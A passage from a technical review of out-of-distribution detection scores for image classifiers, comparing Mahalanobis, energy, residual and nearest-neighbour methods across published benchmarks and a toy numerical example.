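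This may happen because DINOv2's features contain class differences that are small next to other variation, which would make it the second case, or the first. Yang and colleagues instead say that self-supervised features contain no structure that distinguishes classes. That explanation seems less likely, because their method has to remove the directions in which the teacher's class means differ, and AUROC on unseen classes was 76% for EuroSAT and 78% for Fashion.

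Teacher-guided training also reduced error rates here, but they remained high. For the ResNet-50 classifiers, the reported average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on unseen classes fell from 70.12% to 59.07%. Averaging the individual results again gives a smaller drop, about 5 points.

### More residual energy than the theory assumes

The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis arguments both require OOD features to have little residual energy. But Yang and colleagues found that OOD features had more residual energy than ID features in 38 of the 40 dataset splits under ordinary training, and in 39 of 40 with the teacher. They list this higher residual energy as a prediction of the theory.

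The two claims are compatible if OOD residuals are larger than ID residuals but still small in absolute terms. But such a difference can be easy to detect. B's residual energy along $z_3$ is 1, which is a seventeenth of its squared length but 100 times the ID average. Detection depends on how large the OOD residuals are relative to the spread of ID residuals, which the comparison of means does not show.

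Under ordinary training, the features do seem to register other domains. Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 91.21%, and its FPR95 was about half that of energy. The paper's title calls the problem a collapse of sensitivity, which therefore describes logit-based scores better than variance-weighted ones. Most of these networks look like the first case, in which the shift is present in the features but some scores barely reflect it.

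Single-domain training weakens the signal, most clearly in a comparison within DINOv2. The same score had an FPR95 of 1.09% with the frozen network and 22.30% after fine-tuning on the single-domain datasets. Teacher-guided training reduced the fine-tuned figure only to 21.46%. The fine-tuned features may have lost information about other domains, or they may keep it in a form that Mahalanobis distance handles badly. Training a probe on ID and OOD features would help distinguish these explanations.

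### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ran probes of this kind on ImageNet classifiers as part of a broader criticism of existing methods. They argue that the task is to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution, but feature-based scores measure whether its features are far from the training features, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain about its label. A classifier trained to distinguish cars from trucks, for example, need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

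A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy, but when dogs were used as OOD data, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In a plot of the first two principal components, dogs almost completely overlapped with cats. This resembles the third case, although the other 510 components might still separate the two.

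The ImageNet experiments are more direct. For two ResNets and two vision transformers, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then tested it on new examples of both. This "oracle" uses information that no real detector has, yet it could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of images from other classes. Li and colleagues call the shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error, and it remained above 5% even for the largest DINOv2 model they tested.

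"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is linear. Suppose half the OOD inputs in the numerical example have features $(4, 0, 1)$ and the other half $(4, 0, -1)$. No linear function of $z_3$ separates them from the ID inputs, because they lie on both sides of the ID inputs, but Mahalanobis distance flags all of them. The oracle can therefore miss shifts that a nonlinear score might detect. Still, when a classifier trained on the OOD data being tested performs poorly, a detector without that data is unlikely to do much better.

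In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant feature directions hurt the performance of Mahalanobis distance. They applied PCA to the ID and OOD features together, kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, and picked the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear oracle. The features contained most of the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs, but irrelevant variation obscured it. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are designed to reduce such variation using ID data alone, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

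The useful components differed between OOD datasets. For a ViT-S/16, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs much worse. One cannot reliably choose the components without examples of the OOD data. This explains why Kamoi and Kobayashi could reach the opposite conclusion from Ren and colleagues about which directions to keep.

Logit-based scores have a further problem because uncertainty about a label differs from unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label. Classifiers are uncertain about these photographs, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores were also close to chance on images of striped textures, which were unfamiliar but which ImageNet classifiers assigned to classes with ordinary confidence.

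Modelling the density of ID inputs perfectly would not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} ,$$

and ID data provides only the denominator. The group of inputs shifted like D shows the cost. The ID density is known exactly there, but it gives an AUROC of 60%, compared with 76% for a score that uses the ratio.

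Adding an "anything else" class supplies information about the numerator, but only for the kinds of OOD data in the training set. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then classified bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Decodable but not detectable

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) names the two properties that these experiments compare. A shift is decodable if a probe trained with OOD labels can recover it from the features, and detectable if a score fitted only to ID data is high for it.

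The difference is easy to derive for Mahalanobis distance. If OOD features have the same covariance $\Sigma$ as ID features and a mean that differs by $\Delta$, the detector's AUROC depends on the shift only through its length in standard deviations,

$$\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\| .$$

The orientation of $\Delta$ has no effect. A supervised probe can look along the one direction that matters, which avoids dilution.

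The study began with a detector that disables parts of a transformer's attention mechanism and records the features' response as 77 numbers. On a collection of scanned documents with memos as the OOD class, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, while a supervised probe reached 100%. The detector's low score was due to an error in the test. The classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos and retrained the classifier, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

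A probe's success therefore does not show that an input is unfamiliar. If someone labelled the second class of the numerical example as OOD, a probe would separate it from the first class almost perfectly using $z_1$, but every score fitted to both classes would accept it. Balachandran showed this in 20 experiments on CIFAR classifiers. When the reference data included the class labelled OOD, the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 25–78%. Removing that class from the reference data, without retraining the network, raised the AUROC to 81–100%. The probe stayed at 96% or higher throughout, so detectability depends on the reference data as well as the features.

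In correctly constructed tests, the gap between decoding a shift with a supervised probe and detecting it with an unsupervised score was usually modest. The probes reached AUROCs of 87% to 100% across 19 settings with text, images and documents. The best unsupervised score was 0.1 points behind when a CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on house numbers, and 2 to 10 points behind for most near-OOD data. The largest gap was 29 points, for an online discussion group about Macintosh hardware. In one setting, Mahalanobis distance on the network's ordinary features beat the probe, which used the 77 numbers instead. The gaps therefore partly reflect the difference between two representations, and calling the shifts "not detectable" overstates most of the gaps.

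In an earlier version of the paper, Balachandran claimed that the gap grows as OOD data gets closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79, but later retracted the claim. The measure of closeness was the AUROC of an unsupervised detector, and the gap is the probe's AUROC minus the best unsupervised AUROC. A low unsupervised AUROC therefore both made the data count as "near" and widened the gap. With an independent measure of distance between the datasets, the correlation was −0.035.

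### The case for detecting what the features register

A defender of OOD detection can accept much of this criticism and still argue that a score that detects unusual features is useful for any shift that produces them. Li and colleagues grant that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pre-training on many classes generally helps. Balachandran found that all 18 far-OOD pairs in a survey of standard image benchmarks were perfectly decodable. The better of two simple distances detected them with AUROCs of 75% to 100%, and exceeded 88% on all but two pairs.

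This defence makes flags more informative than acceptances, because a large distance is evidence that something about the input differs from the training data, while a small one may only mean that the network never learned the relevant difference, as with the cats and dogs. The defence is also weaker where nobody can predict which shifts will occur. Li and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where unfamiliar situations differ each time.

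When the likely shifts are known, one can choose features that register them. The frozen DINOv2 works well on images from other domains but fails on unseen classes, which is a reason to combine its features with a classifier's rather than discard them. A detector could run both networks and flag an input if its features are unusual in either one. Yang and colleagues did not include such a detector in their comparison. It would need a second network at test time, which their method avoids, and dividing the permitted false alarms between the two scores would make each slightly less sensitive.

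## Which scores work for which kind of shift?

The table lists the inputs that each score flags in the numerical example. Scores based on PCA keep two components, and the nearest-neighbour score uses 5,000 training inputs per class.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Prediction for real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP), energy, fDBD | flagged | – | – | – | Good when unfamiliar images give weak evidence for every class, poor when the logits stay high |
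| Mahalanobis distance, WDiscOOD | flagged | flagged | flagged | – | Good for any departure that is large relative to the training variance |
| Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features | flagged | flagged | – | – | As above, except for changes in length alone |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | flagged | – | flagged | – | Good when the shift lies in directions that separate the classes |
| Marginal Mahalanobis distance, PCA reconstruction error, NECO, ViM | – | flagged | – | – | Good when images break a regularity unrelated to the classes |
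| Nearest-neighbour distance | usually flagged | flagged | flagged | – | Good when the training features vary widely in only a few directions |
| Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean | – | – | flagged | – | Good only for departures larger than the widest variation within a class |

An OOD dataset can contain any mixture of images like A, B and C, so these predictions are about which datasets suit one score better than another. Benchmark tables rarely record the direction in which the features moved, so a good result for Mahalanobis distance and a bad one for energy could come from images like B or C.

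### Two sets of scenes

Liu and Qin compared six of these scores in 2024 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted:

| Score | House numbers | iSUN | Places365 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5% | 54.6% | 62.6% | 66.5% |
| Energy | 54.0% | 27.5% | 42.8% | 55.2% |
| fDBD | 22.6% | 24.0% | 46.6% | 31.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.9% | 24.7% | 44.6% | 37.6% |
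| ViM | 25.4% | 30.5% | 47.4% | 25.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 16.8% | 7.6% | 85.9% | 35.2% |

Mahalanobis distance has both the lowest and highest error rates in the table, 7.56% on iSUN and 85.87% on Places365, although both datasets consist of scenes. The energy score's error rate varies much less, from 27.52% on iSUN to 42.80% on Places365.

The contrast supports the claim that the two scores respond to different movements. But on Places365, Mahalanobis distance accepts twice as many images as energy does, although the example predicts that it flags everything energy flags. Dilution could explain this, since a deviation as small as A's is hard to detect among 512 features.

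The iSUN result does not carry over to another network. On Peng and colleagues' WideResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of iSUN images, while energy accepted 30.6%, close to its earlier value. The implementations may also differ, because Liu and Qin's version of Mahalanobis distance had settings to tune. The basic score has none, so their version probably included extra steps such as changing the input image.

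The training loss mattered more than the choice among the better scores. When Liu and Qin trained the features with supervised contrastive loss, the average FPR95 fell from 31.1% to 11.9% for fDBD and from 33.7% to 12.2% for nearest neighbours.

### When energy and Mahalanobis distance swap places

Peng and colleagues' results for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 show a sharper contrast. They used cropped and resized versions of LSUN, a collection of scene images. The last row gives the average over these five datasets and two more.

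| OOD data | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbours | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.01% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 16.7% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 79.9% | 38.2% | 94.5% | 29.4% | 29.9% |
| House numbers | 87.2% | 44.3% | 69.8% | 42.1% | 32.0% |
| Textures | 85.3% | 42.3% | 79.1% | 41.0% | 35.6% |
| Average of seven datasets | 50.6% | 72.1% | 86.2% | 36.8% | 26.7% |

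Energy and Mahalanobis distance swap ranks depending on whether images of the same kind of scene are cropped or resized, so the content of the images can hardly be the reason. Resizing may leave fine pixel patterns that the training photographs lack, and those patterns could move the features in directions that don't affect the logits. This explanation is a guess, but the same reversal occurred on a DenseNet.

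The simple predictions fail most clearly on the digits. Energy detects nearly all of them, so they must resemble A more than B, but Mahalanobis distance flags none of them. Its AUROC is 43.4%, which means it ranks the digits as slightly more familiar than real test images. Dilution alone would lower AUROC towards 50%, but not below it.

Weak activations could explain the rest. The WideResNet has 640 features, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical ID input is about 640. If a digit's deviations were 10% smaller than usual in every direction, its squared distance would fall to about 518. The digit would then have to deviate by another 11 standard deviations towards the decision boundary to bring the squared distance back to 640. Müller and Hein found that their detector accepted OOD images with short features, which supports this explanation. ViM's acceptance of 97% of the digits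 also supports it, since weaker activations would shorten the residual too. Peng and colleagues did not report feature lengths, so the explanation remains untested.

The digits and EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten characters, account for about 70% of D-KNN's average gain over ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. The energy score already accepted only 1.6% of EMNIST images. On resized LSUN and iSUN, where the energy score did badly, D-KNN and ordinary nearest-neighbour distance were within a point of each other.

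Peng and colleagues describe energy as the best baseline for CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 23.3%. But they also report 18.4% for ViM, which is less than one point worse than D-KNN's 17.5%.

They also treated corrupted CIFAR-100 images as OOD data. These images are still in-distribution under the label-based definition, but they are a useful test because noise should disturb the features in many directions, including those that don't affect the logits. With Gaussian noise, AUROC was 77.9% for energy, 91.1% for Mahalanobis distance, 93.4% for nearest neighbours and 94.9% for D-KNN, an ordering that fits the geometric account. The paper's headline improvement, from 79.7% to 94.9%, is measured against MSP. D-KNN gained only 1.5 points over nearest neighbours.

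### ImageNet-O and a prediction that holds

ImageNet-O offers a more direct test, because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to ImageNet classes. The selection removes images like A. Logit-based scores should therefore fail on a ResNet-50, while scores that use other directions still have a chance. The table gives the AUROCs that Peng and colleagues report for a ResNet-50:

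| Score | ImageNet-O | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 29.4% | 80.4% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| Energy | 41.7% | 86.6% | 90.5% | 86.4% |
| fDBD | 59.3% | 91.9% | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| ViM | 70.3% | 96.8% | 87.1% | 80.6% |
| NECO | 75.8% | 95.7% | 69.4% | 66.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6% | 89.7% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.0% | 97.2% | 84.9% | 79.4% |
| D-KNN | 79.1% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 81.3% |

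On ImageNet-O, MSP and energy do worse than chance, and the scores that compare features with the training features do best. fDBD falls in between, as expected, because it measures distance to the decision boundaries and its denominator reacts weakly to other movement of the features. A different network should remove most of the handicap for MSP and energy, and a test by Yang and colleagues, who developed CORE, supports this. With a Swin-B transformer, energy reached 82.8% on ImageNet-O.

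The textures and iNaturalist columns also mostly fit the example. ViM, NECO and nearest neighbours lead on textures, which had the longest residuals in Wang and colleagues' measurements on another network. fDBD leads on iNaturalist, which had the shortest. Mahalanobis distance is again the exception. It falls 30 points behind fDBD on iNaturalist, which the example doesn't account for. Dilution and uneven feature lengths are likely causes.

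D-KNN's results are harder to reconcile with its rationale. FPR95 rose from 11.9% to 15.9% on textures, which should benefit if the residual view recovers a signal that ordinary nearest-neighbour distance misses. It also rose on ImageNet-O, from 64.9% to 74.5%. The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 62.6% to 47.0%. The average over seven datasets fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%. ReAct, which caps large activations before computing the logits, had a lower average FPR95 of 53.6%, although D-KNN had the highest average AUROC, at 85.2%.

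Changing the activations can improve detection more than changing the score. In Liu and Qin's experiments with a ResNet-50, the activation-shaping methods Scale and ASH reduced fDBD's average FPR95 from 51.2% to 20.9% and 24.4%, respectively. The performance of these methods depends on the architecture, though. Yang and colleagues found that ASH with the energy score had an average AUROC of 83.7% on a ResNet-50 but 36.8% on a ViT. They attribute the failure to ASH's reliance on sparse activations, which transformers lack.

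Different scores can also perform almost equally well. In Liu and Qin's comparison on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 92.9% for fDBD, 92.8% for ViM and 91.8% for nearest neighbours.

### A systematic comparison

Tables like these mix the effects of network, training and dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied all three. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch with three different methods, and fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and Tiny ImageNet. They repeated the runs with five random seeds and compared 22 scores, half computed from logits or probabilities and half from features. They grouped the results by whether the OOD dataset was near, mid or far in their CLIP-based division.

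Their main measure, AUGRC, summarises the risk a system takes on as it accepts more inputs. They compared OOD images only with ID images that the network classified correctly, so flagging misclassified ID images does not improve a score's measured performance.

The statistical analysis looks for a group of leading scores rather than a single winner:

1. Rank the scores within each combination of OOD dataset, training method, ID dataset and metric, and use the Friedman test to check whether all the average ranks could be equal.
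2. If they could not, compare every pair of scores with Conover's test at the 5% level.
3. Link two scores if the test finds no significant difference between them.
4. Report the best-ranked score together with a group of scores that are all linked to it and to one another.

Comparing 22 scores in pairs takes 231 tests, and the analysis does not correct for multiple testing. Under a standard correction, every reported member stayed in its leading group, but other scores could be added. Inclusion in a leading group is therefore more reliable evidence than exclusion from one.

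| Shift | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and maximum logit, often NNGuide | No single family: PCA reconstruction error, ViM, maximum logit and others |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual length, ViM, pNML |

CTM is the cosine between the input's feature vector and a typical feature vector of the predicted class. NNGuide multiplies energy by the input's similarity to nearby training features. Kernel PCA applies PCA after a nonlinear transformation. pNML measures how easily the model could fit the input under different labels.

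The VGG-13 results do not support a general advantage for low-variance directions, even on far-OOD data. In the numerical example, CTM for the first class equals $z_1/\|z\|$, the same value as fDBD, and flags only A. For the ViT, the leading scores mostly measure what lies outside a principal subspace, as we would expect from the account for images like B. Ben Ammar and colleagues also found that the residual score worked much better on a ViT than on a ResNet-18.

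In the study, residual scores worked better on the ViT, which was far from collapse, than on VGG-13, whose weights were closely aligned with its class means. This is surprising because ID features vary least outside the class directions in collapsed networks, which might be expected to favor residual scores. Pre-training may have left the ViT with features that the new classes do not need but that still react to unfamiliar images. VGG-13 was trained from scratch and may never have learned such features.

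Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected the features onto the leading principal components and recomputed the scores. On the convolutional networks, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, though not enough to bring it into a leading group. Discarding low-variance directions therefore usually helped the score most sensitive to them, as it had for Ren and colleagues. On the ViTs, the projection that helped reconstruction error most used a separate subspace for each predicted class, improving that score in 26 of 32 comparisons.

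Scaling features to unit length improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, though it rarely reached a leading group there either. In a separate test on ImageNet models, Mahalanobis distance with scaled features was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score.

The leading groups depend little on the choice of AUGRC as the metric. When the study used FPR95 instead, the score that ranked best under AUGRC stayed in the leading group in 83% of 48 settings. The average group also grew from 2.5 scores to 4.1, so FPR95 separates fewer scores from the best one.

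### Does combining two scores cover both weaknesses?

Energy and residual scores can each detect shifts that the other misses. Adding them can cover these weaknesses, but the combined score can also inherit them. ViM, which adds the two, accepted 97% of MNIST digits as in-distribution, although energy alone detected them almost perfectly.

A short calculation shows when a sum helps. Suppose two scores each have a standard deviation of 1, OOD inputs raise their averages by $d_1 \ge d_2$, and the scores have correlation $r$ in both groups. Their sum separates the groups by

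$$\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

standard deviations. This exceeds $d_1$ only if

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2(1+r)}-1 .$$

If the two scores are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), combining them helps only when the weaker score has at least 41% of the stronger one's separation. With $r = 0.4$, the minimum is 67%. Even when correlation is low, adding a score that carries little information about the shift makes detection worse.

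Kamoi and Kobayashi tried such a combination in 2020. If Mahalanobis distance relies on information that classification does not need, they reasoned, the softmax-based ODIN should complement it. They added the ODIN score to the logistic regression that combines the distances from several layers. To test it on unseen kinds of OOD data, they fitted the regression on one OOD dataset and evaluated it on two others. With the marginal Mahalanobis distance, adding ODIN raised AUROC in six of twelve such tests, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in two:

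| Network and ID data | Unseen OOD data | ODIN | Marginal Mahalanobis | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.9% | 89.4% | 96.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 81.1% | 88.1% | 96.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 68.2% | 74.1% | 86.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 57.0% | 85.1% | 70.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 51.7% | 76.7% | 56.4% |

The failures occurred where ODIN was close to chance. The regression had learned its weights on house numbers, which ODIN detected well (93.9%), so it still relied on ODIN for the new data. When Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted the detector for the same ResNet on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on house numbers, the combination lost only 2.2 points. The weights therefore depend on the OOD data used to choose them.

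CORE avoids this problem by using only ID data. For each class, Yang and colleagues compute the average direction of the residual perpendicular to the class's weight vector. A new input's residual should point in roughly the same direction. CORE standardises energy and this cosine similarity on ID data, then adds them. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight OOD datasets:

| Network and ID data | Energy | Residual direction | CORE |
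|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |

The sum beats both components on all five networks. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 with a ResNet-18 and 0.40 with a ResNet-50. With these values, the formula gives AUROCs of about 83% and 87%, close to those observed, though each correlation comes from a single OOD dataset. They argue that the two signals fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature vector. Perpendicular components can still be statistically dependent, for example if both shrink when activations are weak, so the measured correlations are better evidence than the geometry.

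The paper also says that an anomaly in either signal triggers detection. A sum doesn't guarantee this, because a very familiar value in one signal can cancel an unfamiliar one in the other. A soft minimum, which gives more weight to the less familiar signal, fits that description better, but its average AUROC was 83.8%, versus 84.9% for the sum.

CORE does not detect B either. In the numerical example, the first class's average residual is zero, so it has no direction. If both class means had $z_3 = 2$ instead of 0, the average residual would have a direction and B would lie at $(4, 0, 3)$. B's residual would then point exactly in the expected direction, and CORE would rate B as more familiar than most ID inputs. The cosine ignores both the length of the residual and the variance along it.

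On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, adding the residual direction to energy improved detection on most far-OOD datasets but slightly worsened it on near-OOD ones. AUROC rose from 83.5% to 89.5% on house numbers but fell from 79.2% to 77.4% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues explain that images very similar to the training classes can share their residual directions. ComboOOD, which adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances and uses no logits, was much better than CORE on both CIFAR-100 networks (87.7% and 85.1%). Pairing a logit-based score with a residual score is therefore not always best.

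On a related task, Gogulapati (2026) found in *ShiftGuard* that a feature distance did not help to recognise a classifier's mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The experiment used no OOD data, and Gogulapati makes no claim about detecting shifts. The classifier, a ResNet-18, misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The distance was Euclidean, measured from the centre of the predicted class after scaling each feature by its standard deviation.

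| Score | AUROC for recognising mistakes |
|---|---|
| MSP | 92.30% |
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 92.33% |
| MSP and entropy | 92.35% |
| Distance | 82.24% |
| All three | 88.14% |

Adding the distance made the ranking clearly worse. The 5,000 predictions rated most reliable included 8 mistakes when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the three-signal combination. Based on resampling the test images, the estimated loss in AUROC was between 3.5 and 4.9 points, but the study trained only one network.

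The rank correlation between distance and confidence was 0.39, about as low as in CORE. The difference from CORE is that mistakes on familiar images mostly occur near decision boundaries, as with A, and the logits already measure how close an image is to a boundary. According to the formula, adding distance and entropy with equal weight should have barely changed the AUROC, leaving it at about 92%. The observed loss was larger, which suggests a problem with the fit. Gogulapati points out that most confidence values are crowded near 1, so even a little noise from the distance can reorder them, and that logistic regression does not optimise the ranking. The regression was also fitted on only 76 mistakes.

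### What a practitioner can measure from ID data

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose scores for a network without OOD data for that network. They computed eight measures of neural collapse from the training features and the classifier's weights. The scores tended to rank similarly on networks with similar measurements, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the architecture and training method. They then used the VGG-13 results to train a logistic regression for each score to predict whether that score would be among the best, and applied these models to ResNet-18 networks.

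The method produced shortlists of about eight scores. The next table shows how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22, in units of AUGRC:

| Shift | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The paper emphasises a reduction of 55–80% relative to always using CTM. But this figure is based on the best score in the shortlist, which a practitioner could identify only by testing on OOD data. Compared with random shortlists, which have the same advantage, the reduction is 36% for near and mid shifts and 65% for far shifts. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, the predicted shortlists were no better than random ones. So far, the method works only between closely related convolutional networks.

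A more modest test measures sensitivity directly, by moving the features of held-out ID images along one eigenvector of the covariance matrix and recording how many standard deviations it takes before the detector flags half of them. Along $z_3$ in the numerical example, it takes about 2.4 standard deviations with Mahalanobis distance, while the energy score never changes. In a real network, the same test would reveal null-space directions, dilution and excessive shrinkage together. It shows which movements a detector would flag, but not which ones OOD images will cause.

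ID data also give a rough estimate of the correlation $r$ between two candidate scores, and therefore of how informative the weaker score must be to be worth adding. Estimating the separations $d_1$ and $d_2$ requires OOD examples.

Some scores can become unusable when few reference images are available. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance on a ViT had an average AUROC of 77.8% with all of ImageNet's training images, but 44.8% with about 13 images per class. CORE's average fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%, because it needs one average direction per class, which a few images are enough to determine.

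Choosing the score that best recognises the classifier's mistakes on ID test data would favour the wrong family of scores for OOD detection, although it needs no OOD images. In the systematic comparison, scores based on class probabilities were best at recognising mistakes for both VGG-13 and the ViT, as they were in Gogulapati's experiment. But MSP, which is one of these scores, had the worst (highest) average FPR95 on OOD data of all the scores Liu and Qin compared on a ResNet-18 also trained on CIFAR-10.
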